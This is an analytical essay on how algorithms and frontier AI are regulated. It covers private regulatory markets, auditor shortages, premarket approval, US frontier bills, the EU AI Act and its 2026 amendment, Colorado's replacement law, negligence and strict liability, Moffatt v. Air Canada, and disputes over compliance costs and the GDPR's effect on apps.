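
Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would give private bodies a larger role than auditing. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete with each other for business. The government would supervise them and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed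 the targets. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures write rules too slowly for AI and that governments struggle to hire the experts they need. A private regulator could change its tests within weeks and would profit from inventing better ones. If several countries recognised the same regulator, a developer could also avoid conflicting national rules.

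Developers might choose whichever private regulator demands least. Before the 2008 crisis, companies that sold mortgage-backed investments chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would judge private regulators by results, so a lenient one would lose its licence.

That answer works only when harms are frequent. If the target is the number of injuries caused by driverless cars, a government could see within a year or two which regulator's clients were missing it. But suppose a lenient regulator has two frontier developers as clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that neither causes one in five years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A strict regulator whose two clients each had a 0.1% chance would have a clean record 99% of the time. The government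 would probably see two clean records and have no reason to prefer the stricter regulator.

For catastrophic risks, the government would therefore have to examine how private regulators work. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han found in a theoretical model that paying these regulators for each violation they find can fail to make AI companies safer (*Both Eyes Open*, 2023). They recommend paying private regulators by default and withholding the money when the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. The government would have to be able to find what the regulators missed, which takes some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare it.

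California nearly tried a version of this idea. An early draft of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models. Each body would have followed its own plan for reducing risk and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met its requirements. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

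This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. An injured person would have had to overcome a presumption in the developer's favour, which the developer had in effect bought. Legislators removed both the certification scheme and the presumption. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom's staff also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

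### Too few auditors

All these plans need people who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies that build them. Many people with that knowledge work for the developers or used to. Illinois requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, which will exclude most accountancy firms unless they hire some. California's 12-month rule and its ban on auditing one's own work will narrow the choice further. For example, an organisation that helped a developer design its safeguards could not audit them for compliance with California law.

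METR already has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Working with both lets it compare their practices and carry lessons from one to the other. But if METR's methods miss a risk, both companies may be falsely reassured, just as a second AI model may repeat the first one's mistake. OpenAI's use of four assessors offers some protection, but only if they examine some of the same risks with different methods, rather than each covering a separate topic.

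Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, so that specialists in cybersecurity and model testing can work together, and that the field create an accreditation programme with several grades. They also want legal protection for researchers who investigate AI systems in good faith. These measures would take time to produce experienced auditors, but Illinois's audit duty begins in little more than a year. Illinois would get more from the available auditors by concentrating them on the few developers with the most dangerous models than by asking for a quick review of every company above the revenue threshold.

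## What forms can regulation of algorithms take?

An audit law requires a company to look for faults in its system or pay someone else to do so. Other laws govern whether the company may release the system, how it must build and monitor it, what it owes the people the system is used to assess, and who pays for any harm. These laws apply at different times, and their timing largely determines what they can do about an error nobody foresaw.

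| Form | When it acts | What it demands | What happens to an unforeseen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Before use | Evidence that satisfies a regulator | Tests may expose it; otherwise the regulator must reopen the approval |
| Duties by level of risk | Before and during use | Risk management, documentation, monitoring and repair | The developer should notice it in use and correct it |
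| Rights around each decision | During use, one decision at a time | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | The person affected has to suspect it and ask |
| Liability after harm | After someone suffers a loss | Compensation | Early victims may lose a negligence claim; strict liability helps some of them |

The earlier example of a benefits program that refuses everyone who is paid every four weeks is a good test of each form of regulation, because the office, the auditor and the human reviewers all missed the fault.

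### Approval before release

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made the best-known case for premarket approval in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs and the riskier medical devices may go on sale. Tutt proposed a similar federal agency that would classify algorithms, set standards for them and require disclosures from their developers. It would keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

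The FDA gained its power over new drugs after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. The law did not require the company that sold it to test it for safety first, and Congress changed that the next year. Tutt thought that courts acting after harm had occurred would struggle with algorithms too, because the harm can be hard to detect, measure and trace to anyone.

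An approval agency first has to decide which systems to examine. Tutt sketched a scale that ranks algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain. Robodebt would have ranked near the bottom, since anyone could have worked out its results with a calculator. An agency that used only predictability to decide would not have examined it, so the agency would also need to consider how many people a system affects and how badly.

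Approval can require medical software to meet performance targets and can limit which patients it is used on. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. The developer tested it on 900 patients against targets fixed in advance. It had to detect the disease in more than 85% of patients who had it and correctly rule it out in more than 82.5% of those without it, and it achieved about 87% and 90%. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. Such limits suit machines because their accuracy with one group of patients may be a poor guide to their accuracy with another.

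For most AI devices, the developer only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That comparison can miss a fault that both products share.

Software also changes after approval, and requiring a new application for every update would be slow. Since December 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the developer describes the changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their risks. Suppose the developer of an eye program expects to retrain it for a new camera. The plan might require 500 new images and a detection rate of at least 85%. The developer could then release the retrained program without another application, but only if it met those requirements.

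Such a plan covers only changes that somebody anticipated. If hospitals discover an unexpected fault, the repair may fall outside the plan and need a new review, so requiring approval can delay corrections as well as mistakes. The FDA also relies on checks after release. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and the agency can order a recall.

If an agency tested the benefits program on 1,000 randomly chosen claims, it would expect to find about 30 wrong refusals. Caseworkers would make at least as many, so the agency might approve the program. It would have to check what the wrongly refused claimants had in common to discover the fault.

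### The federal bills on frontier models

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models and block the release of dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals as they stood on 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Tutt's idea, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills leave testing to independent verification organisations.

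The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Unlike most safety rules, a limit on pace can help even when nobody knows what will go wrong, because it leaves more time to find out.

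The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the draft became law, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

It is difficult to write a law about failures nobody has imagined. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain disasters. It treated a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed that risk, but that comparison cannot include dangers nobody has thought of.

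The July text dealt with surprises in other ways. It counted any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not the developer had predicted how it would happen. The regulator would have had to withdraw a verification organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An organisation would also normally have lost its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

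The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, said it would create "a uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. By December, none of the three proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

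### Duties by level of risk

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release most systems without a regulator's permission and sets stricter duties for more dangerous ones. It bans a few practices outright, requires some systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most others alone. Its most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing, and AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

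Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must assess and reduce its risks, use suitable training data and write technical documentation. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight, and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The developer then completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The developer must also register most systems for sensitive uses in an EU database.

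For most of these sensitive uses, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products whose safety laws already require an outside check. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool can therefore declare the tool compliant without an outside examination. National authorities can inspect the tool later but will not routinely do so before it goes on sale.

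Self-assessment depends heavily on technical standards. A developer that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply. Without such standards, the developer has to decide for itself what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and an inspector has little to judge that decision against.

Those standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives this as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. Another was that member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act relies on. The amendment moved the start of the rules for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

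According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for sensitive uses will cover systems on the market before December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with an old hiring tool therefore has a reason to avoid major changes, including some that would make the tool safer.

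The amendment kept one useful safeguard, which requires developers to register any system they judge not to be high-risk despite its use for a sensitive purpose, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but the Parliament and member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley. New York employers that consider themselves exempt from the city's audit law leave no public record. In Europe, a regulator will have a list of the developers that exempted themselves, though not of those that ignored the law.

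The amendment could also improve tests for bias. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity and health, so a company may be unable to check how its system treats different groups. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but does not require anyone to look for bias.

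The amendment also made the law stricter in one area by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It can apply even when the developer never intended the system to produce such material, if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

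The Act also relies on foresight for high-risk systems, because it first requires developers to address known and reasonably foreseeable risks. For other errors, it relies on monitoring and correction after sale. The developer must keep collecting information on how the system performs, correct or withdraw it if it does not comply, and report serious incidents to the authorities. An authority can also demand action on a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

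These duties might not catch the fault in the benefits program. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single wrong refusal might not qualify, even if it was one of 300. The Act also may not cover the program, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system both fit that description.

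### Europe's powers over general models

The delay does not affect general AI models. Since August 2025, their developers have had duties that include writing technical documentation and, for the most capable models, testing them, protecting them against theft and reducing systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

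The July amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many products that a company builds on its own general model, with exceptions in fields such as policing and finance. The office's role also covers AI built into the largest online platforms. Where the Act requires an outside conformity assessment of one of these systems, the office will generally be responsible for that too. National Law Review compares the new powers to those of competition regulators, because the office can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €5 million a day.

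These powers are better suited to unforeseen failures than pre-sale checks are. If a model starts doing something its developer never tested for, the Commission can investigate and order a remedy while people are still using it. But the Commission must first learn of the problem, and the developer holds much of the relevant information.

### Rights around each decision

Colorado first tried duties similar to Europe's. Its 2024 AI Act would have regulated high-risk systems used in fields such as employment, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The legislature postponed the act, which was then due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

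Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. The AI company xAI sued over it in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law. The state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower one.

Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, list what the legislature dropped:

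- a duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination
- yearly impact assessments
- a risk-management programme

The new law gives rights to people who face a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, a home or public benefits. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), these are:

- **Notice.** The deployer must tell people that it uses an automated system in the decision. A prominent public notice is enough.
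- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played.
- **Correction.** The person can ask the deployer to correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
- **Human review.** The person can ask for reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act defines human review more carefully than many laws do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people may not manage this well in practice.

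Suppose these rules bind a benefits office, and it refuses a claimant who is paid every four weeks. (The act covers decisions about benefits but places its duties on anyone "doing business in Colorado", which leaves some doubt about whether it binds public agencies.) The claimant learns from the notice that a program found their income too high. Correcting the data would not help, because every payslip on file is accurate and the mistake lies in what the program infers from them. Human review could help, because a reviewer who reads the payslips may notice that two paydays fell in one month.

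A successful review would fix one case, and the act does not require the office to look for similar cases after it reverses a decision. In Michigan, about 7% of cases went to appeal. If 7% of the 300 people wrongly refused asked for a review and every review succeeded, 279 wrong refusals would remain.

The 2024 Act's impact assessments would have made deployers look across many cases, but the Act focused on discrimination against protected groups. People on four-weekly pay are not such a group, so an assessor might have missed them as well. The new act has one advantage here, because it covers any computation that processes personal data and materially influences a decision, with listed exceptions. It therefore seems to cover a program that follows written rules. But one exception is fraud-prevention technology, and an agency with a system like Michigan's would probably try to rely on it.

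Some of the act's less prominent duties could help outsiders find repeated errors. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and about important updates. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. These records may include the version of the system used, which would let an investigator trace the decisions a faulty version affected. However, a deployer that discovers a fault does not have to tell the developer, so other deployers may never hear of it.

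Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix the violation first. The legislature provided $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, based on an estimate that the work would need four-tenths of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers employers, lenders and landlords across a state, even though the act will apply for only half of that year.

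### Negligence and errors nobody foresaw

When other safeguards fail, the injured person can sue. In most legal systems the usual claim is negligence, meaning that the defendant caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. People have to take care only against risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if

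B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a hospital could spend $10,000 on a check that would prevent an error with a 2% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000, so the hospital is careless if it skips the check. If nobody has thought of the error, nobody can estimate P, and there is no particular check whose cost the court can consider.

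Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) is mainly about people, such as doctors, who act on a system's advice. Selbst argued that users often cannot predict a system's errors or account for them, and that people have a limited ability to monitor a machine. AI also brings new security weaknesses into decisions that did not previously involve software, and its errors may harm some groups more than others. If the user acted reasonably, the injured person may receive nothing.

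Knowing that AI systems make mistakes does not show what the doctor should have done, though a lawyer could argue that it makes every mistake foreseeable in a general sense. A doctor who knows that a program is wrong about 1% of patients still does not know which patients to check, and rechecking them all may cost more than the program saves.

Negligence law handles some unusual AI errors better than others. If a program recommends an absurd overdose and the doctor gives it, a court will probably find the doctor careless, because any competent doctor would have noticed. The law has more trouble with an error that looks plausible but that no human colleague would have made, because the doctor had no reason to be suspicious and the developer may have tested the program thoroughly.

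A negligence claim is easier to make when an algorithm repeats an error. Once an office learns that its program misreads four-weekly pay, further wrong refusals are foreseeable. Later victims can cite the earlier cases if they can get the records, but the first few bear their own losses. Almost everyone who received a false Robodebt demand was in the position of a later victim, because officials had evidence against income averaging before the scheme began. The Australian government settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million, on top of the refunds, and in 2025, ten years after the first debts, agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

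### Strict liability

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car who sued in negligence would have to show that the developer should have foreseen and prevented the fault. Under the directive, she would instead have to show that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court would still have to choose a standard, and might compare the car with a careful human driver or with other driverless cars.

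The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose technical evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the person shows that this is likely. The company stays responsible for faults caused by its later software updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

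Foresight can still matter, because a company can escape liability if it shows that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect to anyone, although member states may restrict this defence. This is much harder to show than ordinary care. If more varied tests would have exposed an unusual software fault, the fault was discoverable, even if no reasonable company would have run those tests.

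The directive's biggest limit is that it covers only some types of harm, mainly death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it does not help a job applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects or a claimant who loses benefits.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of these applicants and claimants. They would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. The applicants and claimants must now rely on each country's ordinary law, along with EU rules on discrimination and data protection.

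In the United States, the SAFE AI draft would make frontier developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Colorado's new act is more modest. In discrimination cases, it divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to their fault, and it voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

### When existing law is enough

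Existing law can resolve some disputes over algorithms. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

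In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

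This was an ordinary negligence claim, and it succeeded even though nobody explained why the chatbot had made the mistake. A company can foresee that customers will rely on what it tells them, so the tribunal did not have to ask whether this particular answer was foreseeable. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the answer and could compare it with the airline's published policy. A rejected job applicant usually has no such evidence.

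The case also concerned only one passenger. Nobody had to find out how many others had received the same wrong answer.

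## What is the case for regulating algorithms, and what is the case against?

Jake Moffatt won money back from Air Canada under ordinary negligence law, and opponents of new rules for algorithms think existing law could settle most disputes in the same way. Supporters of new rules reply that few people harmed by an algorithm have evidence as good as Moffatt's.

New and Castro (2018), in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, make one of the fullest cases against rules that apply only to algorithms. Their publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that takes money from large technology companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that has received money from Google, has made a similar case to Congress. Anyone can check their reasoning, so the funding matters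 most when advocates produce estimates, which are harder to check.

### Errors that other people pay for

People often cannot see the errors that a system makes about them. *Trust Is Not Enough*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, points out that they may not know a system was used at all. It gives the example of grocery shops serving East African Muslim immigrants, which a system flagged for fraud because customers pooled their money for large purchases. A shopkeeper in that position knows about the accusation but cannot see which pattern led to it. The article adds that developers tend to blame such errors on unavoidable statistics, which leaves nobody responsible for correcting them.

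New and Castro answer that some laws already entitle people to reasons, for instance when a bank refuses a loan. They argue that if a decision deserves an explanation, it deserves one whether or not an algorithm made it. That is a good argument for extending the right to human decisions. But a reason only helps someone who can tell that it is wrong, and "income above the limit" would look plausible to a claimant who received two pay packets in one month.

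Buyers also know less than developers about how good a tool is. *Regulating Machine Learning* (Coglianese, 2023) lists this imbalance of information among the standard grounds for regulation. Suppose a good hiring tool is worth $100,000 to an employer and a bad one $40,000, and half the tools on sale are good. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay about $70,000, the average of the two. If a good tool costs $80,000 to build and test, its developer loses money and leaves the market, while the bad tools stay.

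The usual reply is that buyers learn from experience, because a flawed algorithm hurts the organisation that uses it, but experience corrects some errors much faster than others. New and Castro give the example of a bank, which loses money both when it lends to someone who defaults and when it refuses someone who would have repaid. The bank sees only the first kind of loss, however. If it lends to 800 of 1,000 applicants, it finds out how many of the 800 default, but not how many of the other 200 would have repaid.

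Financial incentives correct very little when the harm falls on outsiders. Coglianese gives the example of a pedestrian who is put at risk by a self-driving car but neither bought the car nor agreed to the risk. New and Castro concede this point. They write that a biased parole algorithm hurts the prisoners it wrongly keeps in jail but costs the court system little, and that existing law may respond too slowly. They also discuss Indiana, where wrongful refusals of welfare rose dramatically after the state automated its eligibility decisions. Virginia Eubanks, who studied the case, concluded that officials had designed the system to cut spending covertly. Whatever the officials intended, a wrongful refusal saves a welfare office money, so the office has little financial reason to look for such errors.

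The two sides therefore disagree less about the principle than about how many systems resemble the parole algorithm rather than the bank's. Hiring systems fall between the two, because an employer suffers from a bad hire but hardly notices a good applicant it rejected.

### Is existing law enough?

Lawsuits are a poor remedy when each victim loses little. If a program wrongly refuses 300 people $1,500 each, the total loss is $450,000, but nobody will pay a lawyer $10,000 to recover $1,500. A class action could combine the claims, but only if someone first discovers that the 300 refusals have the same cause.

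In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that existing law covers the harms of AI. He listed remedies including consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and the law on defective products. Public agencies can use many of these on behalf of people who would never sue. He also cited statements by the heads of four federal enforcement agencies that their powers covered automated systems, and by the attorney general of Massachusetts that state law did too.

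Robodebt shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Income averaging already conflicted with Australian law, but nobody enforced that law in time to prevent more than four years of false debts. A new prohibition would not have helped, but a duty to publish tribunal rulings or act on them might have. The case for new rules has a similar weakness, because a new duty also achieves little if nobody enforces it, as New York's experience with its hiring law shows.

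New and Castro would have regulators penalise harm according to fault, with little or no penalty for an organisation that had sensible controls and a large one for an organisation that acted negligently or deliberately. They expect this to encourage organisations to install controls in advance. The Niskanen Center, another think tank sympathetic to markets, praised the scheme but suggested that regulators and industry also consider good practice before harm occurs. A penalty encourages care only if the organisation expects somebody to discover the harm, and discovery is doubtful when the victims cannot see the error.

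### Unfamiliar errors and early rules

Many of the safeguards that protect people from one another's mistakes are informal. No law requires a caseworker to notice that two paydays fell in one month, or a driver to understand what a line of cones means. Legislators never needed to write such rules because competent people do these things anyway. When a machine takes over the task, the safeguard can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, and someone then has to ask for it explicitly.

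Regulators have difficulty knowing what to require because machine errors change quickly. A rule written around the visual mistakes of one model might be pointless a few months later. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no specific duties for developers of general AI models. After ChatGPT appeared the next year, legislators had to add rules for these models, which now dominate the field.

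Opponents of early regulation would therefore wait. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer's position as "permissionless innovation", under which experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) likewise welcomes a federal approach that addresses harms rather than speculative risks, and warns that fifty sets of state rules would raise costs for businesses. Thierer told Congress that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months of 2025. Most bills never become law, so this number overstates how many laws a business must obey, but even a few conflicting laws can be expensive.

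Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period" in which states could not enforce most AI rules. The House approved a ten-year version in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The proposal is weak because people learn little from such a period if nobody has to record what goes wrong. According to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*, other experts told a House subcommittee that overriding state laws so broadly would be reckless.

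Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accept that AI is too varied for fixed, prescriptive rules, reasoning that the Society for Risk Analysis summarises in *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). Rather than have governments wait, they recommend management-based regulation, which requires each company to look for the hazards of its own systems, plan how to control them and keep checking. They compare this approach to a leash because it can move with the technology, unlike a fixed guardrail.

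This approach can deal with errors that legislators did not foresee, because the company has to keep looking for them. But like a management certificate, it can reward a careless plan, so an inspector would have to judge whether the company's search was good enough to find errors.

### One law for many kinds of algorithm

In his earlier paper, Coglianese argues that the most important fact about these systems is their variety. Hospitals use machine learning to find cancers, airlines to fly aircraft and card companies to spot fraud. One company may use the same image model to flag harmful posts and to recommend harmless ones. A system can also perform differently as new data reaches it. Coglianese concludes that no single agency could know enough about medicine, financial markets and cars to regulate the algorithms used in all three, and that specialised regulators should each handle those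 in their own field.

New and Castro agree, and cite the early internet, whose oversight the United States divided among several existing agencies. They admit that many agencies lack technical staff, but argue that a new agency would also struggle to hire them. That shortage can also favour a central office. If a government can recruit only thirty experts, one office of thirty may accomplish more than fifteen agencies with two each.

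General AI models also weaken the case for leaving everything to specialist regulators. When a hospital, a bank and an employer all build on one model, each regulator sees the model's failures in its own field, and none is responsible for the model itself. A sensible division would have specialists regulate the uses and a central body examine the shared models. Coglianese's argument is compatible with this division because it is about uses, but it does count against a single detailed accuracy standard for every high-risk system.

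### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

The best-known estimate of the cost of Europe's AI Act is €31 billion over five years, from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), another publication of the Center for Data Innovation. The report also predicted that the Act would reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

The figure comes from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out with partners for the European Commission. CEPS complained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its work. It had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if the company had previously met none of the requirements. Mueller seems to have applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

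The table scales down Mueller's total to show how much the result depends on that share. The figures keep his assumption that every company starts from nothing.

| Share of AI spending on high-risk systems | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion |
| 35% | €10.9 billion |
| 100% | €31 billion |

In his report, Mueller also said that about 35% of the economy was in high-risk sectors. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses, such as grading students, rather than whole sectors such as education. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller accepted that the debate depends on the share of systems that count as high-risk. He added that his cost figure included setting up a quality management system, which Commission staff had left out because they believed most developers already had one.

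Neither side was disinterested. CEPS was defending its own study, done for the body that had proposed the law. Haataja and Bryson, who also criticise the Commission's analysis, describe the Center for Data Innovation as a "high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*. CEPS was right on the main point, because the most expensive duties never applied to all AI. The true cost could still exceed its estimate. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts it at €3.3 billion a year in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, about five times the figure implied by the 10% row. All these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk duties have not started, and none of the estimates measures the harm the Act might prevent.

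The cost to a small company is easier to estimate. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. (Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gave "up to €400,000", apparently by adding €330,000 and €71,400.) In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", and these costs would weigh more on small companies. The first-year cost would be 13% to 20% of revenue for a company with revenue of €2 million, and at most 0.02% for one with €2 billion.

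Legislators can exempt small companies, as Illinois does by covering only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. But a company that grows past the threshold suddenly has to pay the costs of regulation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. Exemptions also make less sense where a small company can do great harm, and a five-person firm can sell benefits software to a whole country. Relying on lawsuits instead would also favor large companies, because they can survive a case that would bankrupt a small one.

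Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and civil society groups about the Act and held a workshop. Participants said the Act burdened smaller firms disproportionately, and some reported that companies avoided high-risk products. Others saw compliance as a competitive advantage. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study. The 15 interviews are evidence that these reactions occur, but they are too few to establish how common the reactions are.

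### Did Europe's privacy law drive apps off the market?

Opponents of regulation can point to the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, for evidence of how a broad digital law affects innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%.

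Janßen and colleagues argue that a law that raises the cost of developing apps prevents successes as well as failures, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as sharply as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps. This estimate leaves out the value of privacy. They also found that apps became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

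Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical requirements, then carried out the first large removal of apps in its store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had before. The researchers do not deny that the GDPR made some apps unviable, but they think the study greatly overstates how many.

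Google's clear-out makes the one-third figure an unreliable estimate of the law's effect, but it does not account for the results of a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven reported removing an app because of the law, and one in eleven reported abandoning a finished one. The survey covered only developers who stayed in business, so it may understate the damage. Developers may also have blamed the law for apps that were failing anyway.

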